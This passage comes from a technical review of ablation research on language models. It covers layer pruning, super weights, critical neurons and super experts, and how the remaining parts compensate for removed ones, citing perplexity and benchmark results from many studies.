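The gap is wider in Google's Gemma 3 models. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed the layers that direct the most attention to the marker at the start of the text. They reasoned that attention to a token without content contributes little. The intact 12-billion-weight model has a perplexity of 10.18. With a quarter of its layers removed, perplexity rose to 64 under this rule and 306 million under ShortGPT's. With 37.5% removed, it rose to 2,327 and 6.84 trillion. Perplexity in the trillions is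 far worse than guessing evenly among all possible tokens, so the damaged model must assign almost no probability to the words that come next. A model at 2,327 is useless too, and removing layers from the end backwards did better, at 897. Under ShortGPT's rule, removing half the layers gave a lower perplexity than removing 37.5%, at 14 billion.

ShortGPT scores each layer by how much it changes the direction of the vectors passing through it, and treats low-scoring layers as unimportant. Hinostroza and colleagues explain that this rule can fail badly because later layers can amplify a small change until it determines the answer. They prove that, for any dataset without repeated inputs, one can construct a transformer that answers every question correctly but gets every answer wrong after losing its lowest-scoring layer. OLMo's layer 16 is a milder, real example, with a very low score but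 a large effect when removed. Across three models and ten datasets, the score ranked layers substantially out of order in 53.6% of cases.

### Are the middle layers really spare?

The very first layers fit the common summary best. Chen and Wei's results support it, and Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) mostly excluded the first layer from their removal tests in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* because removing it gave such poor results.

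The evidence on the other early layers is mixed. Sok and colleagues compared removing layers from the front with removing them from the back, always keeping the first and last layers. Removing a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's layers resulted in a perplexity of about 130,000 when they came from the front and 1,203 when they came from the back, which is consistent with the summary's account of early layers. But when they removed only one layer in sixteen from Gemma 3, removing from the front did less damage in all three sizes tested. In the largest, with 27 billion weights, perplexity rose from 7.45 to 8.43 when layers were removed from the front and to 17.52 when they were removed from the back. This agrees with Chen and Wei's finding that damage grows with depth as long as the earliest layers are kept.

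The middle layers of Qwen3-8B do seem dispensable. Garcia found that removing layers 15, 17 and 20 raised perplexity by 10.2%, while removing layers 28, 31 and 32 raised it by 48.1%. But OLMo's layer 16 is clearly not dispensable, and SmolLM2's layers 8 to 11 may not be either, although there are doubts about how Wietrzykowski tested them.

*Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) tests models that were trained from scratch with feed-forward blocks in only some of their layers. Concentrating the blocks in the middle 70% of layers tended to work better than spreading them evenly. A model can therefore learn to work without feed-forward blocks in its first and last layers, even though a model trained with those blocks may fail if they are removed.

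Much of the disagreement about late layers comes from the choice of test. In the Llama-3.1-8B experiment that removed a quarter of the layers from the back, perplexity rose from 7.7 to 1,203, but accuracy on MMLU fell only from 65.3% to 52.3%, about twice what guessing would give. Those layers would seem largely redundant to someone who looked only at MMLU. Better perplexity can also accompany worse MMLU accuracy. Sok and colleagues removed about an eighth of the layers of the 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 under two rules. The rule with the better perplexity, 15.2 against 20.0, left MMLU accuracy at 30.0%, close to guessing, while the other left it at 58.4%.

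In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on the same MMLU questions, changing only the scoring. When they compared the probabilities of the offered answers, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the models had to write out an answer, deleting middle and deep layers also caused substantial losses.

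Tests of multi-step reasoning reveal more weak points. Song and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, dropped sharply without layer 6, 23 or 35 (the last layer), in the worst cases by more than 50 percentage points. Removing layer 6 also did the most damage to perplexity in Garcia's single-layer tests.

Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from three models with seven or eight billion weights. Removing certain layers, which differed from model to model, made mathematics and programming scores collapse, while summarization hardly suffered unless the model lost the ability to write coherent text. To check whether the models were only losing track during long answers, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B for the first token of the answer to sums such as (7 + 5) − 6. Accuracy fell substantially when they removed layers near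 the middle, so the removal had impaired arithmetic itself. Removing layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B produced many more unbalanced parentheses in its code. The effect of removing a layer can also differ between mathematics and programming. Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing OLMo's layer 14 lowered its score by about 41% on a mathematics dataset and about 1% on a programming one.

Models that reason at length before answering have more chances to make mistakes. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) describes reasoning models that fell into loops after losing just one or two layers. Some reached the right answer early and then kept rechecking cases they had already ruled out, so longer reasoning no longer improved the results.

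Retraining repairs part of this damage. Shrestha and colleagues removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B, then retrained all its remaining weights on GSM8K's training problems, using solutions written by the intact model. Removing the layers cut accuracy from 79.3% to 0.9%, and retraining raised it to 51.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 89.4%, 2.1% and 65.2%. Scores after retraining, including those of Gromov and colleagues, partly reflect what the remaining layers learned after the removal, so they overstate the original network's redundancy. If a layer fails while a model is in use, there is no time to retrain, so the relevant figure for Llama is the 0.9% measured before retraining.

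## Removing single weights, neurons and experts

Deleting whole layers cannot show how small a choke point can be, because one layer of a seven-billion-weight model holds about 200 million weights. So researchers have also zeroed individual weights, neurons and experts. In some models, this does far more damage than deleting a typical layer.

### Super weights

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a single weight that Llama-7B, one of Meta's original Llama models, cannot function without. They named it a super weight. As a control, they kept it and zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than the super weight.

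| Llama-7B | Perplexity, Wikipedia text | Average accuracy, seven benchmarks | Accuracy on Lambada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.67 | 70.1% | 73.5% |
| 7,000 other large weights zeroed | 6.08 | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| Super weight zeroed | 1,211 | 35.1% | 0.5% |
| Super weight zeroed, its main effect restored | 721 | 50.1% | 12.8% |

Six of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, so guessing keeps the average well above zero. In Lambada, the model had to supply the last word of a passage itself, and it almost never could.

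The search for the weight relied on the arithmetic of the down-projection, the last matrix in a feed-forward block. Each entry of its output is a weighted sum of its inputs:

output_j = Σ_k W_jk × input_k

In Llama-7B, the sum has about 11,000 terms, and normally no single term matters much. If one input and its weight are both far larger than the rest, their product dominates the sum, and the output spikes too. The positions of the input and output spikes then identify the weight.

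Yu and colleagues ran the model once on one prompt and recorded the largest input value and largest output value of each down-projection. In layer 2 (counting from 0), the input spiked at entry 7,003 and the output at entry 3,968, so they suspected the weight in row 3,968, column 7,003. In models with several such weights, they zeroed each suspected weight and repeated the search until the very large values had mostly disappeared.

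The paper lists super weights for nine models, from one in Mistral-7B to six in Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. All are in down-projections, and most are in the first few layers. One is in layer 24 of OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers, although the paper describes super weights as always early. Super weights in the same model often share a row, so they write to the same entry of the residual stream. For example, all four in OLMo-7B are in row 269. A model with several listed weights doesn't necessarily have a single point of failure, because zeroing just one of them may do little.

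Zeroing the super weight made Llama-7B favour common tokens that carry little meaning. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top guess was "the", at 9.0%. Across 500 Lambada passages, the average probability of a comma rose about tenfold.

In the intact model, the super weight produces a massive activation, a value in the residual stream hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical. Zeroing the weight shrank this value by 75%. To test whether this drop explained all the damage, Yu and colleagues zeroed the weight but restored the massive activation (last row of the table). They calculate that this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy.

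The true share may be lower, because two of the seven restored scores equal the intact model's to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying error. On the other five benchmarks, the restoration recovered about 31% of the loss. With or without those two scores, most of the damage has another cause, perhaps the weight's smaller contributions at all the other tokens.

### Size is a poor guide

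In July 2026, Subramanian and colleagues repeated the test on ten models. They used weight positions from Yu and colleagues for five of the models and zeroed the two largest weights they could find in the other five.

| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Positions from activation spikes* | | | |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 |
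| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | infinite |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | infinite |
| *Largest weights* | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | 8.92 | 8.92 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | 9.51 | 9.51 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 11.96 | 11.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 | 12.21 | 12.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | 24.08 | 24.04 |

Perplexity rose 3,663-fold in OLMo-1B and about 4,400-fold in OLMo-7B. Mistral-7B is the clearest case of a single point of failure, since losing one weight also cut its accuracy on ARC-Easy from 80.3% to 25.6%, about what guessing would give.

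The five models in the second half of the table may still have super weights, because a weight's size alone is a poor guide to its importance. A large weight contributes little if the input it multiplies is small, and Llama-7B still worked without 7,000 of its large weights. Zeroing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B had no effect, even though they are larger than those in OLMo-1B (1.20 against 0.83).

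Llama-3.2-1B, one of the five models, does have super weights. Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found four of them in layer 1 using the activation-spike method in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*. With those four weights set to zero, the model answered a simple equation with endlessly repeated fragments of words. Subramanian and colleagues' test does not show whether the other four models have super weights.

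Subramanian and colleagues also ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 Wikipedia passages to check whether the spikes depend on the prompt. Nine weight positions were among those with the largest spikes in every passage, while the next most frequent appeared in 63.3% of passages. But a spike that always appears is not necessarily critical. The nine positions are spread over layers 1 to 12, whereas Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model, both in layer 1.

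### Critical neurons

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, by Qin and colleagues, looks for small groups of neurons that a model cannot function without. Here, a neuron is one entry in a matrix's output, and masking it sets that entry to zero for every token. Masking a neuron in a down-projection therefore disables a whole row of weights, including any super weight in that row.

To rank the neurons, Qin and colleagues added random noise to the input vectors of a 30-token passage 100 times and measured how much each neuron's value changed on average. They then masked the top neuron, the top two, the top three and so on until perplexity on the passage had risen at least tenfold. They did this for 21 models. The table lists some of them, with their perplexities on a larger set of Wikipedia text.

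| Model | Neurons masked | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10^21 |
| Gemma-2B | 9 | 12.58 | 2.36 × 10^16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3,860,000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 17.74 | 1,580,000 |
| Phi-3-mini | 13 | 8.24 | 95,100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28 | 9.36 | 807 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 11 | 12.37 | 401 |
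| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

The rise of 20 orders of magnitude occurred in Gemma-7B, although the paper's abstract attributes it to a 72-billion-weight model. That model, Qwen2.5, ends at about 22,400. The difference hardly matters in practice, because both damaged models are useless.

Whether a search finds a small choke point can depend on how large a rise in perplexity it requires. Qin and colleagues counted 45 neurons in Qwen2.5-32B as critical because masking them raised perplexity nearly 14-fold. When they required a hundredfold rise instead, masking 1,000 neurons was not enough. In Gemma-7B, masking three neurons was enough however strict the requirement.

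The counts may also be too high. The search always masks neurons in ranked order, so a set of 45 that causes collapse can include many irrelevant neurons, and a smaller set might be enough.

Qin and colleagues also tested three models with about 70 billion weights on seven benchmarks, and every score fell to exactly zero. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-choice science questions, guessing would give 25%. The damaged models scored zero because they could no longer write a readable answer, and incoherent responses counted as failures. The scores are therefore little evidence of whether the models retained any knowledge.

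### Four neurons that back each other up

For two small models, Qin and colleagues masked every possible combination of the four critical neurons. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, perplexity on the test text was 17.9 with no neurons masked. The results depended almost entirely on whether at least one of the four remained:

| Neurons masked | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
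|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

If a perplexity above 100 counts as failure, the four neurons are a minimal cut set, because the model fails when all four are masked but not when any three are. None of them is therefore a single point of failure, and masking neurons one at a time and ranking them by the damage would also miss all four. In the smaller model, the perplexity increases from masking each of the four alone add up to 1.6, which predicts a perplexity of about 19.6 with all four masked. The actual perplexity is about 80,000 times higher.

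A larger model behaves similarly. Qin and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B for the capital of France while masking its critical neurons. The probability of "Paris" was 74% with one neuron masked, 46% with two and 0.0005% with all three.

Such backup protects against independent failures, but the four neurons may share a cause of failure. Su and colleagues found four super weights in Llama-3.2-1B, which are in different rows of one down-projection but all in column 1,417, so they multiply the same input. The four critical neurons in the instruction-tuned version may be the outputs of those four rows, though neither paper checks this. If they are, losing that input would remove the large contribution to all four outputs at once, so the input could be a single point of failure even though none of the outputs is.

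The evidence on this is inconclusive. Qin and colleagues also masked neurons in the up-projection and gate-projection, the matrices that produce the down-projection's inputs. Masking the ten highest-ranked neurons raised the small Llama model's perplexity from 17.9 to only 73.6. But the same figure appears in another table in the paper as a result of random masking, so it is unclear which neurons were masked to produce it.

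Masking 1,000 random neurons in the up-projection gave an average perplexity of 113 over 100 trials, with a standard deviation of 191. A standard deviation that far above the average means that a few of the random sets did much more damage than the others, which hints that those sets included important neurons.

Partial damage has a threshold as well. In Llama-3.3-70B, Qin and colleagues multiplied the values of all seven critical neurons by various factors:

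| Factor | 5 | 1 (intact) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | −1 | −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1,296 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 2,194 | 3,850,230 | 25.8 | 189 |

Halving these neurons' values did little harm, but reducing them to 30% of their original size ruined the model. Reversing their signs did far less damage than setting them to zero, so the size of these values seems to matter more than their sign. Losing a value can therefore do more harm than corrupting it, although multiplying the values by five also did severe damage.

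### Super experts

Su and colleagues found that removing just three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, badly damages it.

They classed an expert as a super expert if the largest value its down-projection produced was in the top 0.5%, was more than a tenth of the largest in the model, and occurred in a layer where massive activations form. The boundary is clear in Qwen3-30B-A3B, where three experts reach 744, 540 and 430 and the next reaches 63.5. It is less clear in DeepSeek-R1, where the tenth super expert reaches 67.0 and the cut-off is 61.6.

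To test an expert's importance, Su and colleagues skipped it whenever the router selected it.

| Model | Super experts removed | Average score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8 → 49.4 | 3.8 → 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3 → 43.9 | 6.3 → 10.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering directly | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2 → 55.0 | 8.7 → 59.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning first | 3 of 6,144 | 69.4 → 4.0 | 8.7 → 59.9 |
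| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6 → 1.8 | 3.3 → 5.2 |

As controls, they removed the same number of randomly chosen experts, either from anywhere in the model or only from the layers that contain the super experts. No average score fell by more than 0.4 points.

The last two rows show harder benchmarks, in which the model reasons at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1's score on Math-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 97.6% to 4.0%, and it solved none of the problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. But its perplexity rose only from 3.3 to 5.2. OLMo-7B showed the reverse pattern, with a huge rise in perplexity but a much smaller fall in multiple-choice accuracy.

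Perplexity probably rose just slightly because the test gives the model the correct text before each token it has to predict. With that text, the damaged DeepSeek-R1 gives the right token only about 36% less probability on average. On a mathematics problem, however, it has to continue from its own output for thousands of tokens, and one mistake can lead to errors in everything that follows. In one example, the damaged model wrote a few broken sentences and then repeated the word "the". Anyone testing perplexity alone would probably conclude that these ten experts are not a choke point.

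The controls are weaker for DeepSeek-R1 than for the other models. Five of its ten super experts are shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router. Shared experts make up less than 1% of all its experts, so a random set of ten usually contains none. The random controls therefore can't separate the effect of losing super experts from the effect of losing five shared ones. A better control would remove five other shared experts. Removing ten last-layer experts with large outputs, including that layer's shared expert, did not make the model repeat itself, which is some evidence that losing shared experts doesn't explain the damage. Qwen3-30B-A3B has no shared experts, so its controls do not have this problem.

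A large output alone does not make an expert critical. When Su and colleagues removed three of these last-layer experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, perplexity rose only from 8.70 to 8.71. There are no later layers to depend on the large values these experts produce.

Su and colleagues traced the damage in Qwen3-30B-A3B to one weight in each of the three super experts. All three weights write to entry 940 of the residual stream, and zeroing just those weights also made the model repeat itself. *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a blog post by company researcher Wesel (2025), describes a similar test on several mixture-of-experts models. Only Qwen3 stopped writing coherently, and its critical weights were in the same three experts. Wesel suggests that Qwen3's way of balancing work across experts during training lets them specialize more, but did not test this.

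Most experts are much more expendable. In *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) removed between 10% and 50% of the experts in each layer of three models, the largest with 122 billion weights. Their method estimates the damage from removing a set of experts by adding a score for each expert and twice a joint score for each pair that the router often selects together. If two experts each have a score of 1 and their joint score is 0.5, the estimated damage from removing both is 3. For two with the same individual scores that never work together, it is 2. With half the experts removed, models pruned this way scored up to 6.1 percentage points higher on a programming benchmark than models pruned by a leading method that scores experts separately.

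An expert's score grows with the size of its output, so the method should tend to keep super experts. Tseng and colleagues also never removed shared experts. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Su and colleagues, since a model may be able to lose half its experts and still fail if it loses three particular ones.

### Location, stability and differences between models

The searches for super weights, critical neurons and super experts all led to the down-projection, partly because Yu et al. and Su et al. looked for spikes only around down-projections. Qin et al. also ranked neurons elsewhere, and most of the critical ones were still in down-projections, generally in the early or late layers. Masking the 1,000 highest-ranked attention neurons raised the perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B only from 13.5 to 14.8, but it raised that of Qwen2.5-0.5B from 18.2 to 109, which is not the mild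 effect that Qin et al. describe.

The super experts of Mixtral, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B are in layers 1 to 4, but those of DeepSeek-R1 are spread over layers 8 to 35.

Changing the input rarely changes which parts are critical. Su and colleagues found the same super experts with English, Chinese, mathematical, programming, legal and medical text. Qin and colleagues found three critical neurons in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B with each of 16 passages in five languages. Their search was less reliable on inputs of fewer than ten tokens, where it returned between 10 and 39 neurons for Llama-3.3-70B instead of the usual seven. Wesel found that some spikes in mixture-of-experts models appeared with one prompt but disappeared in an average over 100 prompts. One forward pass can identify candidate parts, but confirming that they matter requires removing them.

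Fine-tuning does not seem to move choke points either. Yu and colleagues found super weights at the same positions in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B after instruction tuning, and Su and colleagues found the same three super experts in four versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qin and colleagues masked the same three neurons in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-72B, and perplexity rose to 51,351 and 22,315. (They give the intact instruction-tuned model a perplexity of 6.48 in this test and 10.23 in their main results, without explaining the difference, but the collapse is unmistakable either way.)

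One super weight survived training on images. LLaVA-1.5-7B answers questions about pictures using a language model derived from Llama-2-7B. Su and colleagues found two super weights in LLaVA, one at row 2,533, column 7,890 of layer 1, the same position Yu and colleagues had listed for Llama-2-7B. Someone who locates a choke point in a public base model therefore has a good idea of where to look in products built on it.

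The number of neurons that must be masked varies much more between models than between inputs, and it has no simple relation to model size. In the seven Qwen2.5 models, from the smallest (0.5 billion weights) to the largest (72 billion), Qin and colleagues had to mask 3, 11, 5, 10, 4, 45 and 3 neurons. A choke point in one model is therefore little help in predicting how many parts another model can lose, even within the same family.

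Vision-language models, which process both images and text, vary even more. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a search that progressively masks neurons in two such models with about seven billion weights each. Masking four neurons was enough to make LLaVA-1.5-7B collapse, while InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B took a few thousand. In both, the critical neurons were mostly in the language model's down-projections rather than in the parts that process images. The models' answers first got worse, then suddenly failed completely.

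The few thousand neurons that the search found in InstructBLIP may be only an upper limit on the smallest set whose loss disables the model. Its language model is a fine-tuned version of the original Llama-7B, which collapses when it loses a single "super weight". If that weight survived fine-tuning, as other super weights did, masking the neuron it feeds should do severe damage by itself.

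## What ablation misses: compensation by the remaining parts

Every removal test so far judges a part by how much damage its loss causes, which can mislead in two ways. If other parts compensate for the loss, the damage understates what the part did while it worked. If the experimenter replaces the part's output with a value the network never produces by itself, the damage overstates the part's role, because some of it comes from giving later parts an input unlike anything in training.

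### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation replaces a part's output with zero. Mean ablation uses the part's average output over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on a different input, usually a random one.

Suppose a neuron has the value 11 when a statement is true and 9 when it is false. The rest of the network subtracts 10 and outputs "true" if the result is positive.

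| Ablation | Neuron's value | Score, true statement | Score, false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 or 9 | +1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Mean | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Resample, from a true statement | 11 | +1 | +1 |
| Resample, from a false statement | 9 | −1 | −1 |

Mean ablation removes exactly what distinguishes true statements from false ones. The score for a true statement falls by 1, which leaves the network unable to classify it. Zero ablation lowers the same score by 11, mostly because it also removes the constant 10 that the rest of the network still subtracts. For a false statement, zero ablation even pushes the score further toward the right answer. Resampling does no damage half the time and reverses the answer the other half, so researchers have to average over many draws.

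Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared these methods on a random half of the attention neurons in several models. Mistral-7B normally predicts the next token correctly 60.1% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 49.7% under mean ablation and 48.0% under zero ablation. Those two figures are close because most attention neurons have values centred on zero. Resampling reduced accuracy to 18–27%, but the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text. Resampling from similar prompts would probably reduce accuracy less.

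A natural replacement value is better than zero for finding out what information a part contributes. But zero is the right value for testing a fault that sets the part's output to zero. The experiments on super weights and critical neurons used zeros, so they show what such a fault would do but may exaggerate how much information those parts carry.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. For example, if Mary and John are out shopping and John hands someone a drink, the model should name Mary as the recipient. The margin, which is the score for the right name minus the score for the other name, averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of cases.

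Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output, while two "negative name movers" lower that name's score. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages, the right name's margin over the wrong one fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, made up for most of the loss. Four of these already behaved much like name movers in the intact model.

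Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal by setting the heads' outputs to zero. Removing the three name movers reduced the margin of 2.57 by 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. To check whether the backups' response mattered, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but fixed the outputs of the backups they had identified at their values from the intact run. The margin then fell sharply.

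Testing heads one at a time in the intact model is a poor way to find these backups. Gong and colleagues measured how much the effect of ablating each head grew after the name movers were removed. Ranking heads by this growth placed a random backup above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact model. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part in every test that ablates a single part of the intact model. The four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B looked almost irrelevant in this kind of test, because losing any one of them alone was harmless.

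### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a much larger model, a 32-layer version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla with seven billion weights. They named the effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

They gave the model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's output raises the score of the model's top answer, with everything else unchanged. The total effect is how much that score changes when the layer's output is replaced with its output from other prompts and later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because losing a layer should also disrupt the later layers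 that use its output.

When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. In the intact model, late feed-forward layers tend to lower the leading token's score, partly erasing what attention layers have added. After the ablation they had less to erase, so they lowered the score less. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. When layer 23 was ablated, almost all of the compensation came from reduced erasure.

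Wang and colleagues suggested that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because they found backups in a model trained without dropout.

They also describe two toy networks that show why ablation cannot distinguish erasure from repair. In both, a part x carries an input u, and a later part f adds its output to x. In the erasing network, f always outputs −x, so the sum is zero whether or not x works. In the repairing network, f outputs nothing while x works and outputs u when x fails, so the sum is always u. Ablating x changes neither sum, even though only the repairing network passes u on.

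### Normalization and erasing neurons

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as a head's direct effect on the correct token's score minus the drop in that score when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and ablating a head sometimes raised the score.

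Part of it comes from the final normalization. If S is the vector's length before ablation and S′ the length after it, and no other part changes its output, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the old score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and ablation shortens the vector so that S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Normalization offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss just by enlarging everything that remains.

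How often ablation shortens the vector depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, resampling shortened the vector 91% of the time and zero ablation always did. Rushing and Nanda put normalization's contribution at roughly 30%, but this figure is only a rough guide because they describe it as a share of the head's direct effect in one place and as a share of the self-repair in another.

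A few neurons in the last feed-forward layer account for much of the remaining compensation. If a head adds 1.0 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the layer's 11,008 neurons offset at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases where that head mattered most. The neurons that did this varied from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

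### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts that seem to compensate for a removed part were already opposing it in the intact model, and that ablation only releases this opposition.

They asked four models with seven to nine billion weights whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differ only in the stated fact. In each model they identified a "core" of one or two neurons that strongly affect the answer. They then varied the core's signal gradually instead of deleting it. If the core's values on the two statements have midpoint m, and Δ is its value on the other statement minus its value on the current one, then setting the core to v gives a dose of

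λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the network intact. At 0 the core doesn't distinguish the two statements, and at −1 it has the opposite statement's value. In the earlier example, the neuron's values were 11 and 9, so m is 10 and, for a true statement, Δ is −2. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0, and resampling gives +1 or −1. Zero ablation gives −10 for a true statement and +10 for a false one, far outside the neuron's natural range. Conventional ablations therefore give doses that the experimenter didn't choose and that can vary between inputs.

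At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later part supported the right answer, by giving that part the value it would have on the opposite statement and recording how far the margin fell. They found that this contribution roughly follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the part contributes when the core is neutral, and the slope γ is how strongly the part follows the core. A part is a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes on the core's signal, and a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning it opposes that signal.

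For one neuron in Llama-3-8B, the fitted line on true statements is −0.011 − 0.032λ. Its contribution is therefore −0.043 in the intact model (λ = 1), −0.011 with the core neutral (λ = 0) and +0.021 with the core reversed (λ = −1). The neuron opposes the core's signal in the same proportion throughout, so it helps the right answer when the core signals the wrong one. Someone who compared only the intact and reversed runs might conclude instead that the neuron had switched on to correct the answer. A part that had switched on would stay at its resting level until the core's signal had dropped far enough, and then rise.

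The same equation can describe a part that looks dormant. If "own" is 0.1 and γ is −0.1, the part contributes zero in the intact model and 0.1 when the core is neutral. Gong and colleagues compared only two states, with the name movers present and absent, so their results are consistent with both a part that switches on when the name movers are removed and one whose contribution grows gradually as their output weakens.

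The core could influence 81 directions (individual neurons or fixed combinations of them), and 68 of these had a slope reliably different from zero. Those 68 consisted of 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Losing the core also reduces what the relays contribute, which makes the damage worse.

Ahmad and colleagues then tested the name-completion heads in GPT-2 Small, using two name movers as the core. Seven of the ten heads that the core could influence followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The paper lists five of them as backups, but their slopes were small, between −0.02 and −0.13. One negative name mover had a slope of −0.89, about 70% of the seven slopes combined. Two other backups showed no measurable response.

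The evidence for a straight line is weaker than these counts suggest. A direction counted among the 68 if it had a reliable slope, whether or not its response was straight. The lines predicted responses at intermediate doses fairly well, with a typical error of 9% of a direction's range, but a curve through the same three fitted points predicted them better. Beyond −1 the responses level off, so the law holds only within the core's natural range.

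The main experiment also covers only one true-or-false task, with the answer read from a single token. Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions in advance because their weights raise or lower the scores of words related to truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold for other parts. They acknowledge that some parts might switch on only after an ablation.

The results also don't rule out a role for normalization. In the counterweights checked, normalization explained at most 0.6% of the change when the core was reversed, and at most 4.5% at doses far outside the natural range. But these experiments replaced the core's signal with an opposing one instead of deleting it, which doesn't necessarily shorten the vector as deletion does.

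### Deleting one direction

Removing part of a vector can also do little damage because the rest of the vector stores the same information. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some quantity from a layer's vectors, and then delete the direction the probe uses. If the network's accuracy falls, they conclude that it needed the quantity; otherwise, they conclude that it didn't.

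*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that deleting what a probe reads can break a network without removing the information, or have no effect even when the network depends on that information. Suppose a layer stores a quantity y twice, as the vector (y, y), and the probe reads the first entry. Deleting that entry leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. If later layers read the first entry, the network fails although y is still there. If they read the second, the output stays the same, even though the network may depend completely on y.

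Jiang found this in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even. After Jiang deleted a single direction, new probes were almost always as accurate as the old ones. Jiang then deleted direction after direction until probes could no longer read the quantity or the search reached its limit. On two of the tasks, deleting a single direction had removed at most 4.9% of accuracy. Deleting the full set removed 78–98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network design, while deleting random sets of the same size removed at most 4%.

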